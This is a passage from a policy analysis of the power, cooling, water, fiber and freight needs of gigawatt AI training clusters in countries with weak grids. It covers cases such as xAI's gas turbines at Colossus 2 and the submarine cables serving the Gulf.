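An aeroderivative turbine takes about 5 minutes to reach full output and can then raise or lower it by about half the turbine's rated capacity per minute, according to the IEA. A combined-cycle plant can take hours to start from cold. Neither responds fast enough to follow the load of a training cluster. The IEA cites one block of AI computers whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

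These swings change the frequency more at a site running on its own generators than they would on any national grid. If all 38 turbines are running with an inertia constant (H) of 2 seconds, which is plausible for machines this light, the 300 MW swing estimated earlier for a gigawatt training run would initially move the frequency at about 2.9 Hz per second. That is faster than the frequency would change if a 2.5 GW national grid with an H of 4 seconds lost the whole cluster. Batteries therefore have to absorb nearly all of the swing.

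The site's batteries need to deliver a lot of power but store little energy. A 300 MW swing that lasts ten seconds involves less than one megawatt-hour. Covering for a failed 34 MW turbine during the 5 minutes a spare takes to start needs about 3 MWh. Ordinary grid batteries store enough to run for an hour or more, so a few hundred megawatts of them would easily do both. Chinese companies have 99 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for the usual type, according to the IEA.

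### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest test so far. Its gas turbines stand about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The company, still named xAI in court papers, started with 18 turbines in summer 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings reported by DeSoto County News.

State emails show that xAI installed 19 turbines between late March and early May 2026, and it appears to have added more than 500 MW since mid-March (Taft (2026), *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*). The 27 turbines on site in early April had a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the company, so the 46 on site in early May probably had a capacity of about a gigawatt. These figures are rated capacity, so they don't show how much of the cluster's load runs on gas.

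Most of the problems were legal. Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* explains that Mississippi treated turbines on flatbed trailers as mobile equipment, which can run without an air permit for up to a year. The state issued a permit for on-site generation in March 2026 (Wittenberg 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*), but xAI kept adding trailers. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April over the missing permits. It asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). A group of residents sued separately over noise that they say keeps them awake.

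On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case and found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules (The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026)). She had already rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case but had not yet ruled on the request for an injunction.

Even the full penalty for one violation a day would come to $45 million a year, about half a percent of the cost of a gigawatt site. An injunction would hurt far more. A haven's government could spare a developer both by writing looser air rules, and it might face no court willing to overrule it. It would have more trouble matching the American pipeline network, turbine suppliers and repair crews that made xAI's pace at Southaven possible.

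### Plans and finished plants

Very few other projects have come this far. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants for US data centers as of August, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. Canada had 11 GW planned and the rest of the world only 4 GW, according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the 93 large AI sites the IEA tracks by satellite will total around 50 GW when finished. Developers have planned more than three times as much gas capacity as those sites could use, and much of it will probably never be built.

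An earlier IEA report used satellite images to track 50 GW of planned on-site plants. In February 2026, 75 percent of that capacity showed no construction and only about 5 percent was complete or nearly so. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site capacity worldwide by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 GW of data centers after setting aside spare capacity.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that plans for the seven largest AI campuses include a total of 45 GW of on-site power. Six of the campuses are in North America and one is in Abu Dhabi. Uptime expects only a quarter of the power in all proposals above 100 MW to be used, because it expects half the projects not to go ahead and half of the rest to fall short of their planned size.

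BloombergNEF calculates that the gas plants announced for US data centers would emit 345 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if developers built and ran them all, equal to 10 percent of the US power sector's 2025 emissions. It attributes the plants to slow grid connections. Developers intend many of them to be temporary, and can shut them down or keep them as backup when the grid line arrives. In a country with a weak grid, no such line is coming, so the turbines have to last as long as the cluster.

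### Three makers and their order books

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan took 90 percent of orders for heavy-duty gas turbines over the past decade, according to an analysis by the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis cited in pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026). GE Vernova also dominates aeroderivative gas turbines.

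In mid-2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of orders and reservations, Siemens Energy had about 69 GW and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines (Dünya's *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı* (2026)). The IEA puts the leading producers' combined output at 50 to 60 GW a year, so this 220 GW backlog equals about four years of production. A heavy-duty turbine ordered from GE Vernova in August 2026 would arrive in 2031, and pv magazine reports waits of up to eight years for some machines. The makers are expanding, mostly inside existing factories, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects waiting times to start falling by 2027.

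The scarcest gas turbine parts are the rotor forgings and the blades for the hottest section. Only a few suppliers can make them, and a new turbine maker would have to buy from the same ones. Some large turbines have left the factory without rotors or blades so that construction could continue around them, according to POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*. The shortage is less severe for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, where POWER reports openings for newcomers. One newcomer is Boom Supersonic, an aircraft start-up that plans to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028.

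Getting turbines also depends on a place in the manufacturers' order books. GE Vernova has about 100 buyers in 25 countries, and a fifth of them are data center operators. A buyer with poor credit or a disputed government cannot move ahead of them. Prices have also risen sharply, and the company expects its 2026 price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent above the 2025 average, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

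Service contracts give turbine makers power over a host even after delivery. They make up $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion order book. An aeroderivative turbine typically needs new hot-section parts after about 25,000 hours of running. If 38 units share the work of 30, each runs about 6,900 hours a year and reaches that limit after about three and a half years. A cluster's turbines arrive together, so they need new parts at about the same time. If the maker withdrew its support, the site could lose most of its power within a year or so of reaching that limit, unless it had bought spare engines or found another repair shop.

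Turbine repair shops are also backlogged. Many turbines from the building boom around 2000 now need major overhauls, which compete with new turbines for the same blades and castings.

### Five gas producers

To fuel a cluster, a country must produce enough gas, have some that it hasn't promised to others, and have a pipeline that brings it to a site where a developer could build. The production figures below are round numbers for the mid-2020s. The shares assume that a cluster uses 1.8 bcm a year.

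| Country | Gas produced (bcm a year) | Cluster's share | Uncommitted gas | Pipeline to a buildable site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkmenistan | about 80 | 2% | Plenty | Yes |
| Algeria | about 100 | 2% | Some | Yes |
| Nigeria | about 40 | 4 to 5% | Some, with poor delivery | Near Lagos and Bonny |
| Iraq | about 30, much of it flared | 6% | None in practice | Partly, around Basra |
| Mozambique | about 9 | 20% | Very little | Only in the south |

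**Turkmenistan** has the best fuel position of the five. It has some of the largest gas reserves in the world but few buyers, and China takes most of its exports. A pipeline completed in 2015 can carry 30 bcm a year from the eastern fields to the Caspian coast, but much of that capacity is idle because no pipeline crosses the sea towards Europe. A cluster on the coast would have gas, a port and ample land. But Turkmenistan imports its turbines, so the project would have to wait for them like other buyers.

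**Algeria**'s grid isn't really weak. Its summer peak is about 20 GW, enough to carry a gigawatt customer under the rule of thumb for isolated grids. The country exports about half of its gas, mostly to Europe, and burns off around 8 bcm a year at its oil fields, over four times what a cluster needs. But domestic demand is growing quickly and the grid has little to spare on the hottest days, so the cluster would still need its own plant. A joint venture between GE Vernova and the state utility Sonelgaz assembles gas turbines near Batna, which would help with delivery. It relies on GE for the most advanced parts, so it wouldn't help if Algeria were refused those parts.

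**Nigeria** has much more gas than it delivers. Its power stations have a rated capacity of about 13 GW, but the grid rarely carries more than 5 or 6 GW and collapsed repeatedly in 2024. Gas plants stand idle because of unpaid bills and damaged pipelines, and theft and sabotage have also kept the export terminal at Bonny short of gas. On-site generation is already normal in Nigeria, and the Dangote refinery near Lagos runs on its own power station of about 435 MW. A gigawatt cluster would need more than twice that and, unlike the refinery, would not produce fuel it could burn when the gas supply fails. It is possible near Lagos, with a large stock of liquid fuel.

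**Iraq** flares roughly 18 bcm of gas a year, ten times what a cluster would burn, but it can't supply its own power stations and has relied on Iranian gas to run them. The flared gas comes up with oil from many separate wells, and it needs collecting pipes and treatment before a turbine can use it. Foreign companies are building these around Basra, but Iraq's power stations need every new bcm, and the country cuts off its citizens' electricity every summer. The gas also stops when oil exports stop, so a war that kept tankers away would shut down the cluster too. In the Kurdish north, an attack on the Khor Mor gas field in November 2025 cut off most of the region's electricity.

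**Mozambique** has huge gas reserves off its northern coast but hardly any gas on land. Its one large new project liquefies gas on a ship at sea. The older onshore fields in the south send most of their output to South Africa and are running down. The bigger onshore project, at Afungi in the north, stopped in 2021 after insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma. TotalEnergies, the French operator, lifted its suspension in November 2025, and first gas is several years away. A cluster there would compete for gas that the project has largely sold in advance.

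### How far gas alone goes

Dozens of countries produce enough gas for a cluster, more than 1.8 bcm a year, and a developer could easily outbid most buyers for it. But of the five countries considered here, only Turkmenistan and Algeria have uncommitted gas already piped to a site where a developer could build safely. Nigeria might qualify at one or two places on the coast. Iraq and Mozambique would first have to build the gas supply, then protect it from attack.

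If manufacturers are willing to sell, turbine supply is less of a limit than reports of five-year waits suggest. Smaller turbines arrive in 18 to 36 months, and a site can start with a few and add more, as Colossus 2 did. Nearly 60 percent of the gas turbines ordered in 2025 went to buyers outside the United States. With help from suppliers, Algeria and Turkmenistan could each probably power a cluster within about five years.

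A government in a hurry could also assign an existing power station to the cluster and leave its citizens with less electricity. This would avoid the wait for new turbines, but the station would still need service contracts, and the decision would be very unpopular in a country that already has summer blackouts.

Without the three big makers, the main alternative is China. Dongfang Electric makes a 50 MW turbine of its own design, but has built it only in small numbers, and a gigawatt site would need about 27 with spares. Chinese factories also make piston gas engines, mostly of a few megawatts each, so a site could use several hundred of those instead. Russia and Iran make turbines too, though both struggle to meet their own needs. A haven that China was willing to supply might therefore still get its power, but later and less reliably. If China had also joined the agreement, a haven would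 have to rely on the turbines it already owned.

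## Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, so a site with one gigawatt of IT power has to release about a gigawatt of heat at full load. Removing that heat can take a great deal of water, a common criticism of data centers in dry countries, but the amount depends mostly on the cooling equipment the developer chooses.

### How heat leaves a rack

Air can't remove heat from the densest racks fast enough. Wood Mackenzie puts the limit of air cooling at 15 to 20 kW per rack, and a GB300 rack draws up to 140 kW. Pumps therefore push a liquid coolant through metal plates that touch the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which releases the heat outdoors.

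There are two main ways to release the heat. An evaporative cooling tower sprays water over the pipes while fans blow air past them, and some of the spray evaporates and carries heat away. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow air over sealed pipes, and loses no water. But a dry cooler can't bring the water in the pipes below the temperature of the air, while evaporation can. When neither method gets the water cold enough, refrigeration machines called chillers have to cool it further, and they use far more electricity than fans.

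Whether a site needs chillers depends heavily on how warm the water can be when it enters the racks. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid cooling with weather data from 57 cities. With water at 33°C, cooling towers could run without chillers for 99.5 percent of the year in every climate zone. Dry coolers needed water at 49°C to do the same. Abu Dhabi was the only exception, needing water one degree warmer in each case. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips accept water at up to 45°C, which would let dry coolers work without chillers on 77 percent of the world's land, though not in the hottest deserts.

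### Water per kilowatt-hour

Engineers measure a site's water use in liters per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of IT energy, a ratio called water usage effectiveness, or WUE. An often-quoted industry average is 1.8 liters. At that rate, a site with one gigawatt of IT power running at full load uses about 43,000 cubic meters a day:

*1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 liters ≈ 43 million liters*

The heat of evaporation gives a similar figure. A liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat as it evaporates, so removing a kilowatt-hour by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters. Cooling towers use more when they also remove heat from chillers or when operators drain water to flush out salts. They use less in cool weather because the air carries off much of the heat directly. Zhang and colleagues calculated a range of 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour, with the highest values in hot, dry regions.

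At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, the site would use about 16 million cubic meters of water a year. That is about 5 percent of what the Taweelah desalination plant in Abu Dhabi, one of the world's largest, can produce at its capacity of about 909,000 cubic meters a day. The Imperial Irrigation District, which supplies farms in the California desert, is entitled to about 3.8 billion cubic meters a year from the Colorado River, about 240 times the site's use. The site's water would irrigate about 8 square kilometers of alfalfa there, a little over twice the area of the Abilene site.

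### The same site with dry cooling

The table uses the lowest and highest annual PUE and water use that Zhang and colleagues calculated. The low values come from conditions in which chillers hardly run, and the high values probably come from very hot places where the water enters the racks at only 20°C.

| Site with 1 GW of IT power | PUE, evaporative | Water used (cubic meters a day) | PUE, dry | Extra power for dry cooling |
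|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool climate | 1.074 | 9,000 | 1.071 | None |
| Desert, water at 20°C | 1.182 | 63,000 | 1.191 | 9 MW |

Dry cooling appears to have almost no energy penalty in both rows, but the penalty is larger between these extremes. In Abu Dhabi, with water at 34°C, a cooling tower would need almost no chiller cooling, while a dry cooler would need it for much of the year. Across all the simulations, the worst dry result exceeds the best evaporative one by 0.117, so the penalty averages at most about 117 MW. At the electricity price in Epoch AI's cost model, 117 MW costs about $85 million a year, or 1 percent of the site's annual cost.

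Hotter water would avoid most of that penalty. At 50°C, even Abu Dhabi could run dry coolers without chillers almost all year, with a PUE of about 1.07 or 1.08. But PUE overstates the benefit of hot water, because chips leak more current as they get warmer, and that extra electricity counts as IT power, which doesn't raise the PUE. Zhang and colleagues found that total energy use with evaporative cooling was lowest with water at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco, well below the temperatures that give the lowest PUE. It isn't clear yet whether Vera Rubin chips draw more power at 45°C.

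These simulations assume very efficient electrical equipment, and real sites often do worse. Evidence from operating sites supports the same conclusion, at least outside the hottest places. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) compares data centers in several climates and finds that well-designed dry systems can match the PUE of evaporative ones in climate zones 2 to 6. Zone 2 includes Phoenix, Arizona. The finding doesn't cover zone 0, the hottest, which includes Abu Dhabi.

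For a country with little spare generating capacity, the power that cooling needs on the hottest afternoon matters more than the annual average. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), evaporative cooling commonly needs 25 to 35 percent less power than dry cooling at the summer peak. If dry cooling drew 300 MW then, evaporative cooling would save 75 to 105 MW. To save the water, a developer could instead buy another 100 MW of turbines for around $250 million, under 1 percent of the cluster's cost.

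Many sites could combine dry and evaporative cooling. Zhang and colleagues tested towers that spray water only when the air is warmer than a set temperature. Median water use was 1.2 liters per kWh when the towers sprayed almost all the time, 0.37 when they sprayed only above 20°C, and 0.03 when they sprayed only above 30°C. A Gulf site would save much less, because its air is above 30°C for much of the year. In a two-year American trial, a hybrid system cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 liters per kWh without using more energy.

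### What a hot climate costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site in a hot climate costs $60 million more over its life than one in a cool country like Finland, because its PUE is higher. They estimate that a year's delay would cost about nine times as much, and say the analysis is similar for a one-gigawatt site. Before accounting for the war with Iran, they rank the United Arab Emirates first of ten countries for data center returns, ahead of Finland, because projects there start up sooner.

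That estimate suits a developer who can buy extra power to make up for the heat. If a host has exactly one gigawatt to offer, every megawatt used for cooling is one less for chips. At a PUE of 1.07 the gigawatt leaves 934 MW for computing, and at 1.19 it leaves 840 MW, a tenth less. That loss still matters less than the supply problems that would keep a cluster from opening in most countries with weak grids.

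### What large sites actually use

None of the three largest sites in Epoch AI's November ranking appears to rely mainly on evaporation. Satellite images show air-cooled chillers at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 121 air-cooled chillers at the Memphis site by September 2025, enough for about 200 MW, and xAI has since added large arrays of dry coolers. The first chillers were in place just over six months after land clearing began, so cooling need not delay a project. New Carlisle cools its chips with outside air, which works because Amazon packs its Trainium2 chips less densely than NVIDIA packs its own.

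Amazon uses some water at New Carlisle on warm days, but it plans to use none for cooling from October to March and to use it for only a few hours on an average day in the other months. AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the company's water withdrawals in the whole state at 91.7 million liters in 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the site had 398 MW of IT power from late June 2025 and 626 MW from late December. It would have used about 1.9 TWh by the end of the year at full load, or 1.3 TWh at 70 percent. Dividing the water withdrawals by these energy figures gives a rough WUE of 0.05 to 0.07 liters per kWh. The water figure is the company's own and may include other sites in Indiana, and Epoch infers the start dates from satellite images.

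Colossus 1, the same company's older site in Memphis, used several times as much. It bought more than 25 million gallons from the city utility in March 2026, or about 3,100 cubic meters a day, according to the local group Protect Our Aquifer, cited in the Memphis Flyer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, so this is about 0.4 liters per kWh at full load. Purchases had more than doubled since the previous summer, when they peaked at 381,000 gallons (1,400 cubic meters) a day, according to utility bills cited in Daily Memphian's *What a year’s worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025). At the March rate, a gigawatt site would need about 9,000 cubic meters a day, roughly a fifth of what the industry average implies.

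A site with dry coolers may still need some water. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimates that a 150 MW site would use 970 million gallons a year with water-cooled chillers and 69 million with liquid cooling and dry coolers. Scaled to a gigawatt, those figures are about 67,000 and 4,800 cubic meters a day.

### Water at the power plants

Power plants also consume water, which WUE leaves out. Thermal plants in the United States consume an average of 0.47 gallons (1.8 liters) per kWh, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. On-site evaporative cooling consumes the same amount on average, so a cluster that used cooling towers and bought power from such plants would consume more than 80,000 cubic meters a day in total.

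The type of power plant supplying the cluster matters more than average water consumption across plants. Wood Mackenzie puts consumption at 3.1 liters per kWh for plants with evaporative towers. If such a plant supplied a dry-cooled cluster at a PUE of 1.08, the plant would consume about 80,000 cubic meters a day while the cluster used almost none. Dry cooling would still save water overall. In the worst case, it would need an extra 117 MW, which would evaporate about 8,700 cubic meters a day at the plant, but it would save up to 63,000 cubic meters a day at a desert site.

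The turbines and piston engines that developers install for speed use very little water because they have no steam to condense. Solar panels need water only for occasional washing, and steam plants on a coast can use seawater. An inland steam plant can use dry cooling, but Wood Mackenzie says this adds $160 per kilowatt to its cost and lowers its efficiency by 7 percentage points. A plant whose efficiency fell from 40 to 33 percent would burn a fifth more fuel for the same output.

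### Whether water rules out desert states

Water may be less of an obstacle for desert countries than is usually argued. Al Fusaic's *Sustainable Pathways for OpenAI's Stargate UAE* uses a figure of up to 25.5 million liters a year per megawatt, but describes the Abu Dhabi project as a 5 MW facility. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects that the site will have 1,000 MW of IT power by early 2028. Even at that size and Al Fusaic's high rate, it would use about 70,000 cubic meters a day, less than 8 percent of the capacity of the Taweelah desalination plant.

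*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) makes a broader version of the claim. It says that using a million liters of water for a supercomputer is harmless in the rainy Pacific Northwest but "would cripple local public infrastructure" in a dry region. That may be true of a small inland town, but the Taweelah desalination plant can produce a million liters in under two minutes.

Desalinating the water would also add little to a cluster's power use or cost. A modern plant uses about 3 kWh of electricity per cubic meter, so supplying 43,000 cubic meters a day takes about 5 MW. At 50 cents per cubic meter, close to the price at Taweelah, the water would cost $8 million a year, or a tenth of a percent of the site's annual cost. Water therefore doesn't rule out a Gulf state, which could cool a gigawatt cluster with desalinated water or use dry coolers to keep the water for its citizens.

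Dry cooling is safer for a country that expects disruption, because a cluster with cooling towers has to shut down if the desalination plant stops and the cluster's water tanks run dry. A single day's supply would fill 17 Olympic pools. Desalination plants also need new membranes every several years, and companies in the United States, Japan and South Korea dominate that market. China also makes membranes, as well as large numbers of chillers and dry coolers, so a site could probably still cool its chips if only Western suppliers refused to sell to it.

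### Where water does bind

Water is a limit in inland towns with small supply systems. Google's data centers in The Dalles, a drought-prone town in Oregon, used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's consumption, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026). A gigawatt site at 1.8 liters per kWh would use more than seven times as much. Even where the annual supply is ample, pipes and pumps are often too small for the hottest days, when cooling towers need the most water (*Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, 2026). Operators who can't get enough water must use dry cooling, which raises power demand on those same days.

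A rich state can pump water over long distances. Saudi Arabia, for example, pumps desalinated water more than 400 kilometers inland to Riyadh. A poor landlocked country in the Sahel cannot do this, so a cluster there would need dry coolers and a power supply that uses little water, such as piston engines or solar panels with batteries.

Drought does much more damage through the power supply than through the cooling towers. Itaipú passes about 3.5 cubic meters of water through its turbines for each kilowatt-hour, roughly 2,000 times what a cooling tower needs to remove the same amount of heat. In a drought, Paraguay will therefore run short of electricity long before it runs short of cooling water. The same is true of Laos and Ethiopia. Dry cooling wouldn't help any of these countries, because it saves only a little water and uses slightly more power.

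A cluster can also worsen disputes between neighboring countries whose farms, cities and power stations share the same rivers. Kyrgyzstan generates most of its electricity at dams on the Naryn, which feeds the Syr Darya. It wants to release water in winter, when its people need heating, while Uzbekistan needs the Syr Darya's water in summer to irrigate its fields. A cluster would add a constant load to a system that already runs short in dry years, leaving less electricity for homes in winter or less water for farms downstream in summer.

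Rivers can also limit the output of thermal power plants. Wood Mackenzie notes that low flows and high water temperatures have forced reactors in Europe to cut their output. These cuts come in heat waves, when a cluster's chillers are working hardest, so in countries that rely on inland reactors, less of that capacity should be counted as firm in summer.

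## Fiber links, submarine cables and the delivery of hardware

A cluster also needs a data link to the outside world and a way to bring heavy equipment to the site. The data link is usually easier to provide, because training moves a lot of data between chips but very little in or out of the site.

### What training sends and receives

The training data has to come in, and the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, have to go out. Link speeds count bits while file sizes count bytes of eight bits, so:

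*transfer time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second*

Sending one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes about 22 hours. A model with five trillion weights at two bytes each is ten terabytes, which takes a little over two hours to send at 10 Gbit/s. Real links lose some capacity to overhead and other traffic, but even at half speed the training data would arrive in under two days, while a large run lasts weeks or months.

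A petabyte is a generous estimate for text, since fifty trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) at about four bytes each take up 200 terabytes. Video is much bulkier, and ten petabytes of it would take nine days to transfer at 100 Gbit/s. If the link were too slow, a courier could bring a petabyte on nine of the largest solid-state drives.

The weights are even easier to move. A satellite link uploading 100 megabits per second would send ten terabytes in a little over nine days, and carrying a drive out in someone's luggage would be faster. Cutting a haven's cables therefore couldn't keep a finished model inside the country.

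The chips in a training cluster have to stay in step, and in a single-site cluster all the traffic between them stays inside the site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates the network demand of training as very high, above that of serving users, a rating that makes sense for this traffic. It also counts insufficient fiber among the physical limits on a region.

### When a small link isn't enough

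Some models now use outside tools, such as web search, during training. If 100,000 copies of a model each loaded a two-megabyte web page every ten seconds, they would need 160 Gbit/s of bandwidth. Fetching only the text, at perhaps 50 kilobytes a page, would cut that to 4 Gbit/s. A developer could also keep local copies of the pages and software the model uses most, though a model that needs live services would stop learning from them whenever the link failed. Splitting one training run across distant sites needs far more bandwidth.

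Serving users can need much more bandwidth than training, depending on what they ask for. If ten million people read answers at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second, and each token takes 100 bytes including addressing and formatting, the site would send out 400 Gbit/s. Ten million video streams at 5 megabits per second would need 50,000 Gbit/s, or 50 terabits per second (Tbit/s).

Distance matters less for text responses, because light takes about 200 milliseconds to travel through 20,000 kilometers of fiber and back, and a person waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice that delay. Reliability matters more, because customers will leave a service that keeps going offline.

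### How six places connect

International bandwidth statistics understate the capacity small countries could have, because they count roughly what a country's networks use or buy. A single pair of fibers can carry 10 Tbit/s or more if the owner installs better equipment at the ends. High-voltage power lines often carry fiber inside the wire that protects them from lightning, so a site beside a large dam may already have a link.

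| Place | International bandwidth (Tbit/s) | Submarine cables | Land routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 0.6 to 0.85 | None | Brazil, Argentina |
| Bhutan | around 0.1 | None | India |
| Laos | under 1 | None | Thailand, Vietnam, China, Cambodia |
| Iceland | over 100 (capacity, not use) | To Scotland, Denmark, Ireland and Greenland | None |
| Kazakhstan | a few | None to the open sea | Russia, China, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan |
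| UAE and Saudi Arabia | tens | Many, on several coasts | Each other and neighboring states |

These are rough orders of magnitude. For Paraguay, ITU's *Measuring the Information Society Report 2018* gives 19.2 kilobits per second per internet user in 2017, when 61 percent of the population was online. That is about 80 Gbit/s for the country, and growth of 25 to 30 percent a year since then would give the range in the table. A 100 Gbit/s link would add a lot to Paraguay's traffic but would be a routine purchase for a network operator. BuddeComm's *Paraguay Telecoms Market Report* attributes high broadband prices to the country's dependence on its neighbors' cables, but a cluster's developer could easily pay those prices.

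Bhutan has the weakest connections of the six. Its two international gateways, through Mumbai and Kolkata, share a route through Kolkata and Siliguri, India, and the country lost its internet when Cyclone Amphan hit that route, according to The Bhutanese's *Third Gateway stuck due to political turmoil*. The government plans a third gateway through northeastern India and Bangladesh, now due in early 2027 with an initial capacity of 10 Gbit/s. Sending a petabyte at that speed would take about nine days.

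Bhutan pays about $7 a month for each megabit per second through Siliguri, according to Business Bhutan's *Digital Lifeline stuck at the Border*. At that price, a 100 Gbit/s link would cost $8.4 million a year, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of a gigawatt site's annual cost. The problem is that all three of Bhutan's gateways cross India, which could close them.

Laos and Kazakhstan have more neighbors to choose from. Most of Kazakhstan's traffic to Europe crosses Russia, and a planned cable under the Caspian Sea to Azerbaijan would give it another route. Iceland has ample capacity, but every cable lands in a NATO member or Ireland, so a coalition of Western governments could disconnect it.

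The Gulf states have far more bandwidth than a cluster needs. Mauldin (2026) explains in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, that the UAE's cables mostly land at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz, while most of Saudi Arabia's bandwidth arrives through the Red Sea. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar depend more on Hormuz but also have land connections to Saudi Arabia. ynet's *ספינות הקשורות לאיראן עקבו אחר כבלי תקשורת במפרץ*, an Israeli article on a Financial Times investigation, describes those three as wholly dependent on the cables under the strait. Mauldin's account is more specific and more credible, though he warns that the land links may be too small to carry all the traffic.

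Landing cables outside Hormuz doesn't fully protect them. Fujairah faces the Gulf of Oman, where the same investigation found that four ships linked to Iran had slowed, circled or loitered over cables in October 2026. A naval expert at the British think tank RUSI said this could be a coincidence, or Iran could be showing that it can cut them.

### Recent cable cuts

Ships' anchors and fishing gear cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults a year. An ordinary repair takes a few weeks. When the West Africa Cable System failed on October 29, 2026, Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase* reported that a repair ship would arrive 13 days later. Congo Telecom had already switched to backup links and reported no loss of service.

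| Place and date | What broke | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tonga, January 2022 | The cables linking the islands to each other and abroad | Five weeks for the outside link, almost 18 months for everything |
| Vietnam, February 2023 | Five international cables | Nine months for all five |
| Red Sea, February 2024 | Three cables | Six months |
| Red Sea, March 2025 | One cable (PEACE) | About three weeks |
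| Red Sea, September 2025 | Four cables | Five months for three of them |

The Tonga and Vietnam figures come from *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026), the PEACE repair figure from Gulf News, and the other two from Mauldin. The fourth cable from September 2025 was still out of service when Mauldin wrote in March 2026.

The war in Yemen can delay Red Sea cable repairs for months. In 2024 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen's coast, hit the cargo ship Rubymar with a missile, and its anchor dragged across three cables before the ship sank. Permit delays in Yemeni-controlled waters then held up repairs for months, according to TechCentral's *The internet has a Strait of Hormuz problem*. Repair ships are also easy targets because they have to stay still while they work.

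The September 2025 cuts to Red Sea cables slowed the internet in India, Pakistan and parts of the Middle East but didn't disconnect any of them. At least 17 cables pass through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Operators keep using this route because an established path costs 15 to 30 percent less than a new one, according to TechCentral.

If a cluster were used only for training, losing its international connections for several months would be a nuisance. The data would already be on site, and staff could keep working without outside help if they had copies of the software they needed. The loss would be a bigger problem for an operator running the site from abroad, and a company that relied on foreign users for its income might lose most of its revenue.

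### Who builds and repairs the cables

Four companies build most long submarine cables: Alcatel Submarine Networks, which the French state owns, SubCom in the United States, NEC in Japan and HMN Tech in China. A host country that fell out with the West would probably have to buy from HMN Tech or rely on its existing cables.

Nikolich and Gallo count about 22 ships in the world equipped to repair submarine cables. To find a break, engineers send a pulse of light down the fiber and time its reflection. The ship then hooks the cable, raises the broken ends, splices in a spare length and lowers it again. Regional agreements decide which ships respond. The agreement for much of the Pacific relies on three operators, one of which is a Shanghai company that Chinese state firms control.

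Nikolich and Gallo worry that Beijing could hurt the United States in a war by refusing to send its cable repair ships. A coalition could also withhold repair ships from a haven. In the Gulf, the Emirati company e-Marine is responsible for repairs, and in March only one of its five ships was inside the Strait of Hormuz.

Builders can also stop work in a war zone. In March 2026, ASN suspended work on the Gulf branch of 2Africa, the Meta-led cable around Africa, and its ship was stuck off the Saudi port of Dammam. Most of the branch was already on the seabed, but the last five kilometers, where the cable comes ashore, remained unfinished, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026). In May, a maritime data firm claimed that ASN had also paused all repairs in the region, but ASN hadn't responded when The National asked about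 it.

### Getting the racks there by air

A rack of 72 chips weighs roughly 1.5 tonnes, so the 6,000 racks in a gigawatt cluster weigh about 9,000 tonnes, which would take 90 flights by a freighter that carries 100 tonnes. Network and storage equipment would add more weight. Each rack costs around $4 million including its share of the network, so even at $10 a kilogram, air freight adds only about $15,000 per rack.

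Landlocked countries can have hardware flown in if they have a long enough runway. The airport at Ciudad del Este, near Itaipú, can take large freighters. Bhutan's only international airport can't, because it sits in a narrow valley, so the country's racks would have to come by truck from India. A landlocked country's neighbors could also stop air deliveries by refusing overflights, but only if all of them refused.

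### Moving a large transformer

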